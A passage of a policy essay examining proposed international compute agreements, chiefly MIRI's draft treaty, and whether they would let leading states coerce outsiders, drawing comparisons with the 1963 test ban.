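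Scholars also disagree about whether states would have good reason to attack. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If so, a nuclear power could tolerate a rival's lead rather than risk a war to stop it. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe and might attack out of mistaken fear. That possibility makes the threat of attack more credible but also more dangerous, because a government could be attacked over a breakthrough it was nowhere near making.

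The threat would also not be "mutual" for most of the world. The United States and China could each retaliate for an attack on their data centres, but a middle power with an ambitious AI project and no nuclear weapons could not. It would face the kind of one-sided threat that China called blackmail in 1963.

### What a treaty would add, and what it might take away

The United States can already deny chips to almost any country, attach conditions to their use and punish governments that help its rivals. A treaty would add little to these powers unless it secured China's cooperation. A state can now turn to Huawei if it loses access to American chips, or resell chips to Chinese buyers and ignore American complaints. If China agreed to the same limits, both options would shrink. States would lose little today, because Huawei has few chips to spare, but they would lose more as Chinese production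 grew.

That cooperation might not need a formal treaty. Jane Vaynman, whose work with Coe described superpower collusion over nuclear weapons, proposes with Tristan Volpe an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and companies would join partly to avoid losing access to valuable markets. Such a cartel might put much the same pressure on outsiders as a treaty would.

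A treaty would also make the pressure last longer. The United States issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, dropped it in May, relaxed its controls on China the following winter and tightened them again in November 2026. Middle-tier states escaped the rule's caps within four months because they and the chip industry had to persuade only one government, whereas changing a treaty would require several to agree.

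A treaty with predictable rules could also protect outsiders. The Commerce Secretary can now add a country to the licensing list without consulting it, whereas a treaty could require evidence and a hearing first. Limits on members' training runs would stop them from extending the lead that makes their chips valuable, and inspections could remove a pretext for sabotage. The treaty would have to state these restraints explicitly. If it limited training but not chip export controls, the United States would remain free to refuse licences, just as it remained free to test underground after the 1963 test ban.

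## What would proposed compute agreements do to states outside them?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a complete draft agreement to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not restrict others, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore has to restrain states that never sign it.

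### Two states in charge

An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its first two members. All its positive decisions would need consensus, including any decision to admit a third member. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and check training runs, and each Council member could veto the Body's decisions.

The other parties would have very little say. They could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them, and any amendment the Council agreed on would take effect for every party. The United States and China could therefore rewrite the treaty for all members, whereas amending the 1963 test ban took a majority of its parties. The two governments would also receive everything the Technical Body learned, and their inspectors would have to approve larger training runs in person. If Brazil joined, a Brazilian university that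 wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from an American inspector and a Chinese one.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and lets the rules change quickly when the technology changes. They expect some other powerful states to bargain for a seat on the Council before joining.

Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China claims it as a province. The draft's commentary suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Under a similar arrangement for compute, the coalition would depend on an outsider for most of its chips.

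### How long it takes to reach the ceiling

Parties would have to report in advance any training run between 10²² FLOP and the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also have to submit the code, open the data to supervised checks, and use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling, including DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

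How hard the ceiling is to reach depends on how many chips a state has. At 40% of its full speed, an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. The ceiling therefore takes

10²⁴ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days.

That is 29 days on 1,000 chips, or about five years on 16 chips, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues more cautiously assume that developers use less precise arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast, and use half of the chips' capacity. Each chip then does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

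| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ a second | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ a second | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 289 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 28 hours |

The 16-chip limit works fairly well on either assumption, since few projects would wait two years for one training run. A larger hidden cluster is a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A data centre just under that size could exceed the ceiling in about three days.

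Sales records would help find some of these clusters, but not all. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to small companies and unknown owners.

Inspectors could search buildings and question technicians inside the coalition. States outside it would have no duty to admit inspectors, so the parties would have to rely on spies, satellites and defectors to monitor them. The draft encourages the parties to monitor outsiders but does not require it. An outsider with nothing to hide would have trouble proving it unless it accepted inspections voluntarily.

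### Bans on research

A limit on compute becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP using one twenty-seventh of the compute. On 16 chips, at the slower speed in the table, training would take 67 days instead of five years.

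The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips and how they are made. The Technical Body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which must stop. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would remain unrestricted.

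These bans would not bind states outside the coalition but would still affect them. Parties could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply tools for it. A university outside the coalition would lose foreign partners and much of the published work it now reads for free.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries in a post that AI researchers will move to states that stay out of an agreement. Few people can advance the most capable models, so even a handful of emigrants might matter. The team wants researchers who cross the coalition's red lines to risk arrest even if they have moved abroad, and wants governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to "rogue states". It also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

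According to the post, research outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but this would take a state with little compute many years. That estimate seems reasonable, because the threefold annual gain came from a worldwide community with plenty of chips for experiments, and a small, isolated group would probably progress more slowly.

### What outsiders would lose

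Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI applies this restriction to trade, so parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state outside the agreement.

A second, much broader trade rule would require parties to get the Technical Body's permission to sell an outsider any other "advanced" chip, which the draft defines as one made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology is more than a decade old, and the definition covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Even if the coalition approved nearly all of these sales, an outsider with no interest in advanced AI would still depend on its permission to import everyday electronics.

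The draft does not stop outsiders from renting chips in member states, where inspectors could see how they used them. According to its commentary, parties could ban this too, and could stop outsiders from using AI models over the internet. Such a ban now looks more likely than when the team wrote the draft, because leading AI companies are giving their models a growing share of AI research. The commentary assumes that the AI of August 2025 could not do much to advance this research by itself, and says that if that changed, governments would need to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

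The MIRI Technical Governance Team's post adds several penalties. Parties would ban imports of AI services from outsiders, whose companies could otherwise undercut competitors that pay for safety and monitoring. They would also restrict outsiders' access to raw materials for chips, and might disrupt or sabotage prohibited research. If a country with many advanced chips still did not join, parties would impose trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. The team argues that most such countries depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so they would find it hard to hold out.

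The burden would vary widely between states. A poor country with no AI chips would lose little at first, as long as it could still rent computing power and import phones. A state with 5,000 H100s could keep them, but they would wear out or become outdated within a few years, and it could not replace them. Until then, it could reach the ceiling in six days, so the coalition would have reason to treat it as a danger.

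The post cites North Korea and Iran as good historical examples of how to deal with states that pursue a forbidden technology. Both states came under pressure, but neither is a good example of pressure working. North Korea kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and inspectors still cannot verify Iran's enriched uranium.

### When the parties could use force

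Article XII lets parties take "Protective Actions" against any state that is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try, whether or not it has joined the agreement. These actions include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and are supposed to be a last resort after sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

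That order does not apply in emergencies or when time is short, and time would often be short. A state with 10,000 H100s could pass the ceiling in three days, but sanctions take months or years to work. The coalition would therefore have to act on signs that a state intended to start a training run, and intentions are easier to misjudge than a finished run.

Another clause in the draft lowers the standard of proof by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A state outside the agreement that repeated the training of DeepSeek-V3, a model freely available since December 2024, would fall under this presumption even if it only wanted a better chatbot in its own language.

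The draft's legal basis for acting against outsiders is weak. A state cannot violate limits it never accepted, yet Article XII describes outsiders as acting "in violation of" them. The draft also cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right concerns armed attack, and the parties would have to read it very broadly to cover the training of an AI model.

Any party could decide on its own to act, but it would have to publish a statement of the action's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It could not use the action as a pretext to take territory or change a government. Scher and colleagues argue that other agreements leave the possibility of force unstated, and that writing it down makes deterrence clearer and allows rules against misuse.

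The Council would review each action afterwards and could punish an unjustified one. But a finding against the attacker appears to need consensus, so the United States or China could block a verdict on its own strike. Only parties can use the complaints procedure, so an outside state whose data centre had been destroyed would need a party to complain on its behalf.

Article XII also commits the other parties not to treat such an action as a provocation, retaliate against it, or impose sanctions over it. Kennedy sought a similar promise from Khrushchev in 1963 for action against China. Under this draft, the United States and China would make each other that promise in advance for action against third states.

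### Joining and leaving

Members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, keep using existing AI, and run their own data centres under inspection. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal would also give them access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Lower-income members would get technical help and have some of their costs paid. The founders would pay for most of the monitoring in the early years, so states that joined later would pay less to take part.

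Some of these benefits, such as the technical help and the subsidised computing, are new, but many states already have others. A country that can buy chips freely today would lose that freedom when the agreement began and regain part of it by joining. The draft's commentary counts the ability to own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive, although joining would only remove a threat that would not exist without the agreement.

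Members would also remain dependent on the Council to trade chip-making machines among themselves. Such trade would require the Council's unanimous agreement, because a state might join, build factories and then leave.

A party could withdraw on the same grounds that the 1963 test ban allows, but it would have to give a year's notice instead of three months' and spend that year removing or disabling its AI clusters and chip-making equipment under the coalition's supervision. A country with 20,000 H100s would give up hardware worth about $600 million at 2025 prices. South Korea would apparently have to dismantle or hand over the modern factories of Samsung and SK Hynix. After withdrawing, a state would be open to the same use of force as any other outsider.

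Scher and colleagues say that these terms go beyond what they can readily find in earlier treaties, and justify them on the grounds that one departure might restart the race. They also describe stronger measures that they left out of the draft. One is switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Another is building important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

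The harsh exit terms give a cautious government a reason not to join. A state that joins and later withdraws is supposed to surrender its chips within a year, whereas a state that never joins keeps them, at least until they wear out or someone attacks them.

### Other proposals

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, came with an earlier version of the same plan, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its training limits, trade rules for outsiders and article on force are almost identical to those in the later draft. The main difference is who makes the decisions. Every party would have a vote in an annual conference, and a 15-member council would make most decisions by majority. Five council seats would belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, without a veto, and ten to elected states from different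 regions. Any party could block an amendment by voting against it. Unlike under the later draft, an outsider that joined would gain some influence over the rules.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a milder Secure Chips Agreement. The states that make advanced chips, which are the United States and some of its allies, would sell large quantities only to countries that met international safety standards. An International AI Agency, probably without China as a member, would check compliance. A country that fell short could buy again once it complied. The restriction would cover only the most advanced AI chips, which are fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected.

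Belfield does not propose military force or sanctions on the wider economy. But while MIRI's draft would hold members and outsiders to the same ceiling, he would let members go on building more powerful AI, preferably in a joint project between the United States, its allies and leading companies. Outsiders would fall further behind as long as members kept scaling up. He acknowledges that critics could call the arrangement as unfair as the NPT, and that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He replies that export controls already restrict many buyers, and that under his plan they would at least know how to regain access.

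The "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would control chips after their sale. Each chip would come with a licence for a fixed amount of computation, and would stop or slow down once it had used that amount. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence if the chip had moved to a forbidden country or belonged to a forbidden owner. Firmware updates could add a simple version to existing chips within about a year, though a skilled government might defeat it. A secure version needs new hardware. The plan also includes quotas for individual buyers and limits on how many chips the world produces, with fines and loss of supplies for violators. It does not provide for military strikes, and working licences would reduce the need for them, because a regulator could disable an outsider's chips by letting their licences run out.

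The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes a similar approach in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In their comparison of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten list his measures as licences for developers, advance approval of training runs, a register of chip locations, and switches that can turn chips off. They do not list a ban on exporting chips to outsiders. Only three of the eight proposals include such a ban, and MIRI's agreement is the only one that also restricts ordinary chips. The comparison covers technical measures, so it does not show which proposals would use sanctions or force.

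The oldest of these plans is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. Its central rule was a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The parties would have later negotiated an agency to enforce the ban, so the hardest questions about states outside the treaty remained open.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What outsiders lose | Is force foreseen? | Who decides |
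|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | All parties, led by the United States and China | AI chips and chip-making machines; free access to other modern chips; possibly wider trade | Yes, by any party, as a last resort | The United States and China, by consensus |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | All parties | Much the same | Yes, on the same terms | A council of 15, mostly by majority |
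| Belfield | Chip-producing allies, and buyers that accept the standards | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | No | The chip producers, with an international agency checking compliance |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | States, chipmakers and cloud companies | New chips, and renewal of licences for chips they own | No strikes, but remote shutdown of chips | An international council sets rules and national agencies apply them |
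| Aguirre | AI developers and owners of large clusters | No chip export ban listed | Remote shutdown of chips | Authorities that license developers and approve training |

The proposals differ most in what they would do to a state that already has chips and refuses to cooperate. Belfield's proposal would end chip sales to that state and let its existing hardware age. The pause button would switch the hardware off, if the technology worked. MIRI's draft would allow other states to destroy the hardware.

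### How close are governments to any of this?

None of these proposals is near adoption. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and suggested reaching their agreement in stages. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would jointly promise to avoid certain uses of AI, including being the first to use it in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Later they would exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems, warn each other of large training runs, and test ways of verifying limits. They would negotiate a ceiling only after these steps.

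The nearest recent step toward a compute agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to alert one another to serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and it does nothing to states that stay out. The United States and China, which would run MIRI's coalition, did not sign it.

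On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Guterres cannot require any state to negotiate, and the framework could be much weaker than a cap on compute.

President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Earlier that month he had told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. A verified agreement that bound China equally might meet that condition. MIRI's draft would be harder for his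 administration to accept because, by MIRI's own account, it gives up the American lead.

Congress may be more receptive. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason described the bill, which has not passed, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, but a new law would normally still need Trump's signature, and a treaty would need the support of two thirds of the Senate.

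## Does the objection hold against a compute agreement?

States could build a coalition around compute in two ways. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China lead together, and every other state decides whether to join them. This resembles 1963, when rival powers agreed on a rule and tried to get everyone else to accept it. Under Belfield's plan, the United States and its allies would set the terms and China would probably stay outside, which is closer to the export controls they already have. The objection's four premises apply quite differently to these two coalitions.

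Neither coalition exists, so the closest critics mostly raise other objections. Chinese officials complain about American export controls, and American sceptics worry that China would cheat.

### The charge China makes now

In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, published by China's Ministry of Commerce, the Chinese government opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" and said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. Two years later, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" at a UN meeting, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). By April 2026 the ministry was accusing Washington of coercion outright, as China Daily's *China urges US to stop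 technological coercion* (2026) reported. That July, in his Shanghai speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) opposed "placing one country's security over that of others" and warned against creating "new historical injustice in AI".

These complaints are about what the United States does alone or with its friends. The principle of equal decision-making would also rule out the MIRI draft, in which two governments decide for everyone, but China's would be one of the two. China criticised the nuclear order for decades and then joined the NPT as a recognised nuclear power, so it may set aside its principles if it is offered a share of control.

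In September 2026, Chinese state media came closest to the argument of 1963. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state newspaper Global Times replied that he wanted to "strangle" Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown only once the gap had widened (ABC Color, *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU*, 2026, in Spanish). It called his tools "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*).

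Zhou Enlai similarly told the Kenyans that the strong collect what they need and then propose a limit. But Amodei does not speak for the American government, and President Trump dismissed his proposal within days. Global Times also weakened its own case three days after the editorial, when Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported Chinese experts as saying that Americans who wanted a slowdown and those who opposed one were both trying to contain China. If every American position is taken as evidence of the same motive, no American position could count against the charge.

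The full objection is that members of a compute treaty would use it to extract concessions from non-members. None of these statements contains that whole argument, which can only be made by combining their complaints about other things.

### What the members would keep

The first premise, that the strong members keep the capability that matters, holds for both coalitions. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would keep their chips, the models they have already trained, and their nuclear weapons. The draft limits training but not military use of existing models. The two governments could also change the thresholds for everyone.

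A ceiling on training also leaves a large gap in how much AI each state can run. A state with a million chips can run 62,500 times as many copies of a model as a state with 16 chips of the same kind. This gap matters more than it did a few years ago because, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, reasoning models can gain new abilities from the computing power they use after training, without a new training run.

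On the other hand, a trained model is much easier to share than a nuclear test result. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how China, held back by American controls, has concentrated on spreading cheap, near-frontier models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Whoever has the weights can run the model, so a state that downloaded them before an agreement began could still run it afterward, whereas outsiders in 1963 had no such access to the results of 200 American tests. But the members could stop releasing new models, and Outlook Business' *China Or US?* reports that China has already considered restricting foreign access to some of its most advanced ones.

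Members of a US-led coalition might keep much more. Belfield would let them go on building more powerful AI, and some Americans see that as the purpose of controlling chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage in compute lets them do so. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the United States and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial as well as a political interest in this advice. France complained in 1963 that the test ban would freeze the great powers' lead, whereas a coalition of this kind would be trying to widen its members' lead.

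### What outsiders would lose

A state that gave up atmospheric nuclear tests lost a way of developing bombs and almost nothing else. Compute is different because the same chips serve hospitals, banks and armies. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe that a lawyer, a fraudster and a protein designer can all use the same model on the same day. They argue that inspectors therefore could not tell weapons from ordinary business. For the same reason, cutting off a state's chips would hurt people who have nothing to do with weapons.

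The second premise, however, is specifically that outsiders lose the means to resist, and a state can lose a lot of economic growth without losing those. China would keep its nuclear deterrent, Huawei's chips, and its control over critical raw materials, which Rhodium Group thinks it could use to cut short American and allied AI plans. The premise is weak in this case because a US-led coalition could make AI development slower and more expensive for China but could not leave it defenceless.

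The objection is much stronger for a middle power facing the United States and China together. Malaysia has no nuclear weapons, no company like Huawei and no near-monopoly on a metal that chipmakers need. If both powers refuse to supply it, it has few other suppliers.

How much such states would lose depends on the agreement. Daley considers a milder one, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, with no cap on model capability. Other states would lose no chips under those terms. They might even gain, because a warning to both governments would make either less likely to react in panic.

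### Developing countries

Most countries have very few advanced chips for a coalition to take away. According to a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, a few countries and leading companies hold the advantages in computing power, data, models and standard-setting, while many developing countries lack infrastructure and a real part in making the rules. For these developing countries, an agreement would mainly close off a future option, as the test ban did for Kenya. Kenya could develop its economy without a bomb, but it is less clear that a country can do so without its own computing industry, especially if it cannot count on renting computing power from abroad.

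India made the same complaint about rules earlier, against the NPT. At a meeting that Fudan University also reported on, one speaker wanted poorer countries to help write the rules for AI and not just be "recipients of rules". Chinese officials make a similar argument. Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI policy at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said that AI should not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy", according to the ministry's *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). As in 1963, China has its own reasons for speaking on behalf of poorer states.

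The actions of those states' governments are better evidence of their views. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Brazil and reports 10 African and 12 Asian founders. The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional AI centres, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, but did not promise them chips.

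Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that China is betting on developing countries that cannot afford the leading American models and do not want to be "rule-takers" in institutions that others built. She adds that free Chinese models give Beijing a chance to make other countries depend on its technology. She will not believe WAICO is gaining ground, however, until a broader range of states joins.

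Other developing countries have chosen the American side. India led the case against the NPT, but PBS reports that it belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led framework for AI supply chains, along with the Philippines and several rich allies. So developing countries do not share one position on who should govern AI. Many seem to be looking for a supplier, and a US-China agreement would end the competition that lets them choose one.

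### What the members would want

In 1963, China feared nuclear blackmail in general, since a state that could threaten it with nuclear weapons might demand anything. The members of a US-China coalition would share one demand, that nobody else train very powerful AI. A state could usually comply by not starting such training. That is a real loss of freedom, but a much smaller concession than giving up an island or changing its government.

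The two powers would find it hard to agree on any wider demand because they currently want opposite things from other states. The State Department has drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June 2026. According to Outlook Business, which relies on Reuters, the draft warns them that they could lose their place in the American coalition if they also join a competing one: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

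The state newspaper China Daily complained in *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (2026) that Washington "coerces" other countries "into making an either-or choice". By the test of threats and offers, this is right about countries already in Pax Silica, since they would lose something they now have unless they complied. The threat is mild, because Pax Silica is not binding and offers its members shared investment opportunities rather than a guaranteed supply of chips. Reuters also could not establish when the letter would go out. Still, American officials were prepared to use access to an AI coalition to get political alignment, which has nothing to do with preventing a catastrophe. This supports the third premise better than anything China could point to in 1963.

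China would veto such a demand in a council that worked by consensus. But the veto would protect outsiders only from joint demands. The United States could still press Malaysia about its relations with China, and China could press Kazakhstan about its relations with the United States. The two might also agree to overlook how the other treated its own neighbours.

If a US-led coalition offered China chips in return for accepting a training ceiling, China would face the kind of conditional demand that counts as coercion. If the coalition only wanted to stay ahead, there would be nothing for China to agree to, and the arrangement would be exclusion. China's commerce ministry has accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", and "monopoly" would describe this second case more accurately than "coercion". Amodei's combination of cooperation and continued chip controls does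 not fit clearly into either case. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to frontier compute. American supporters of a slowdown need an answer to her question, because a state has little reason to accept limits if accepting them changes nothing.

### What the agreement would add

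An agreement enables coercion only if it adds to what its members could do anyway. Suppose a middle power's AI project is worth 10 to it with American chips, 2 with Chinese chips and nothing without either. The United States can reduce the value from 10 to 2 on its own by withholding its chips. If China then withholds its chips too under the agreement, the project loses the remaining 2. The agreement therefore adds only a fifth of the total damage, and the rest comes from power the United States already has.

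If Chinese chips improve until the project is worth 6 with them, the state loses 4 from American controls alone and another 6 if China joins them. The fourth premise is therefore fairly weak today for a US-China coalition, but it will strengthen as Huawei catches up. A lasting agreement signed now would also remove better Chinese chips as a future alternative before most countries could use them.

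Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, doubt that two powers would be enough. They argue that AI is already too widespread for the United States and China to manage as Washington and Moscow managed the bomb, and that it lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised plants. They cite, among other evidence, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek under American controls. That success shows that a country with China's engineers and factories can get around a cut-off, but this is little help to a country without them.

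The wider cartel they propose would have one set of rules for privileged members and stricter conditions for everyone else. Members would give military AI technology or security guarantees only to states that followed the cartel's standards for marking military AI. This is a very clear example of what critics of asymmetric treaties object to. The security guarantees would give members more leverage than the technology, because a state that depends on an ally for its defence cannot easily refuse the ally's conditions. But the United States already has such alliances, so the cartel would mostly give it a new way to use the power it already has.

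A US-led agreement would add even less, because American and allied controls already exist. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny AI technology to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea without a treaty, through American action and "focused pressure on U.S. allies". They cite estimates that the West's choke points will last five to ten years. A treaty could make the existing controls last longer.

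The case for compute agreements may have added to American power before any agreement existed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the current export controls partly to the idea of "compute governance", which treaty advocates also rely on. If chips are the part of AI that governments can control most easily, a single government can act on that without a treaty.

Inspections could also give the inspecting states power through what they learn. Daley explains that an inspector checking whether a training run stayed under a limit might find out how quickly a state can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its military. He is concerned about the United States and China spying on each other. A small state that let inspectors in to prove its compliance would run the same risk, with much less chance of learning anything in return. Daley suggests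 designing the monitoring to reveal only whether a state complied, but calls it conjecture whether this can work against a determined government.

The members would also depend somewhat on other states. Daley notes that a real agreement would need cooperation from those that host chips and cloud services. Those states could bargain over the terms before they helped. Few countries could do that in 1963, because the three original parties needed nobody's permission to stop their own tests.

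### Three differences from the test ban

**The members would stop too.** The test ban let its original parties keep improving their weapons underground. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would give up the most advanced training altogether. This weakens the objection, because an outsider could catch up while they stood still. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of *g* each year, a state with a thousandth of the members' compute catches up after

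*t* = ln 1000 / ln *g* years.

At the recent rate of *g* = 3, that is a little over six years. If the draft's ban on research slowed progress to *g* = 1.5, it would take about 17 years.

But members that have stopped also have more reason to worry about anyone who has not. When China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, the United States stayed in the test ban and lost little by doing so. A coalition that had halted its own AI work in order to prevent superintelligence could not treat an outsider's large training run so calmly. The members' sacrifice makes the agreement fairer, but it probably also makes them press outsiders harder. A US-led coalition that kept training would have neither the added fairness nor the added reason to press outsiders, who might never catch up.

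**Cutting off chips could work without force.** By 1963 the Soviet Union had stopped helping China build a nuclear bomb, but China built one anyway. American officials who wanted to prevent this were left discussing air strikes and sabotage. Advanced chips are much harder for a state to replace when it loses its supply, as China's own manufacturers have found. The coalition could slow such a state for years without attacking anyone, so fewer people would die.

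This also makes pressure easier to use. A nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out may ruin the state that makes it, whereas a state that refuses to sell chips loses a customer. Governments can refuse sales often, over small matters, and without announcing a threat. China's phrase "nuclear blackmail" describes this poorly, but the weaker party may have less room to refuse than China had. Refusing sales also doesn't affect chips a state already owns, which is why the MIRI draft still provides for strikes.

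**An outsider's project might endanger everyone.** A Chinese bomb was mainly a danger to China's enemies. If the MIRI team is right about superintelligence, a single careless project anywhere could kill people in every country, including the one that built it. Outsiders would then gain from an agreement that restrained others. Suppose a state values its future at 100, and an agreement lowers the chance of losing it from 5% to 2%. That reduction is worth 3 to the state, so it gains overall if losing its chips sets it back by 2. It would lose overall if the agreement lowered the risk by only one percentage point.

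The non-aligned states made a similar judgement about fallout in 1963, and most of them signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. They could measure radioactive debris, but nobody can yet measure the chance that AI escapes control, so the states asked to give up chips would have to trust estimates from the countries that benefit from the lead. China's foreign ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering" in his response to Amodei's essay.

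Beijing does not dismiss the danger, though. Xi said in Shanghai that governments must "forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's forum that this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but that it is unclear whether China's leaders mean the same thing as Western safety researchers. In the United States, the Center for American Progress argues that policymakers in both countries should heed a letter in which employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, without specifying a method. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, which may at least let them compare their concerns.

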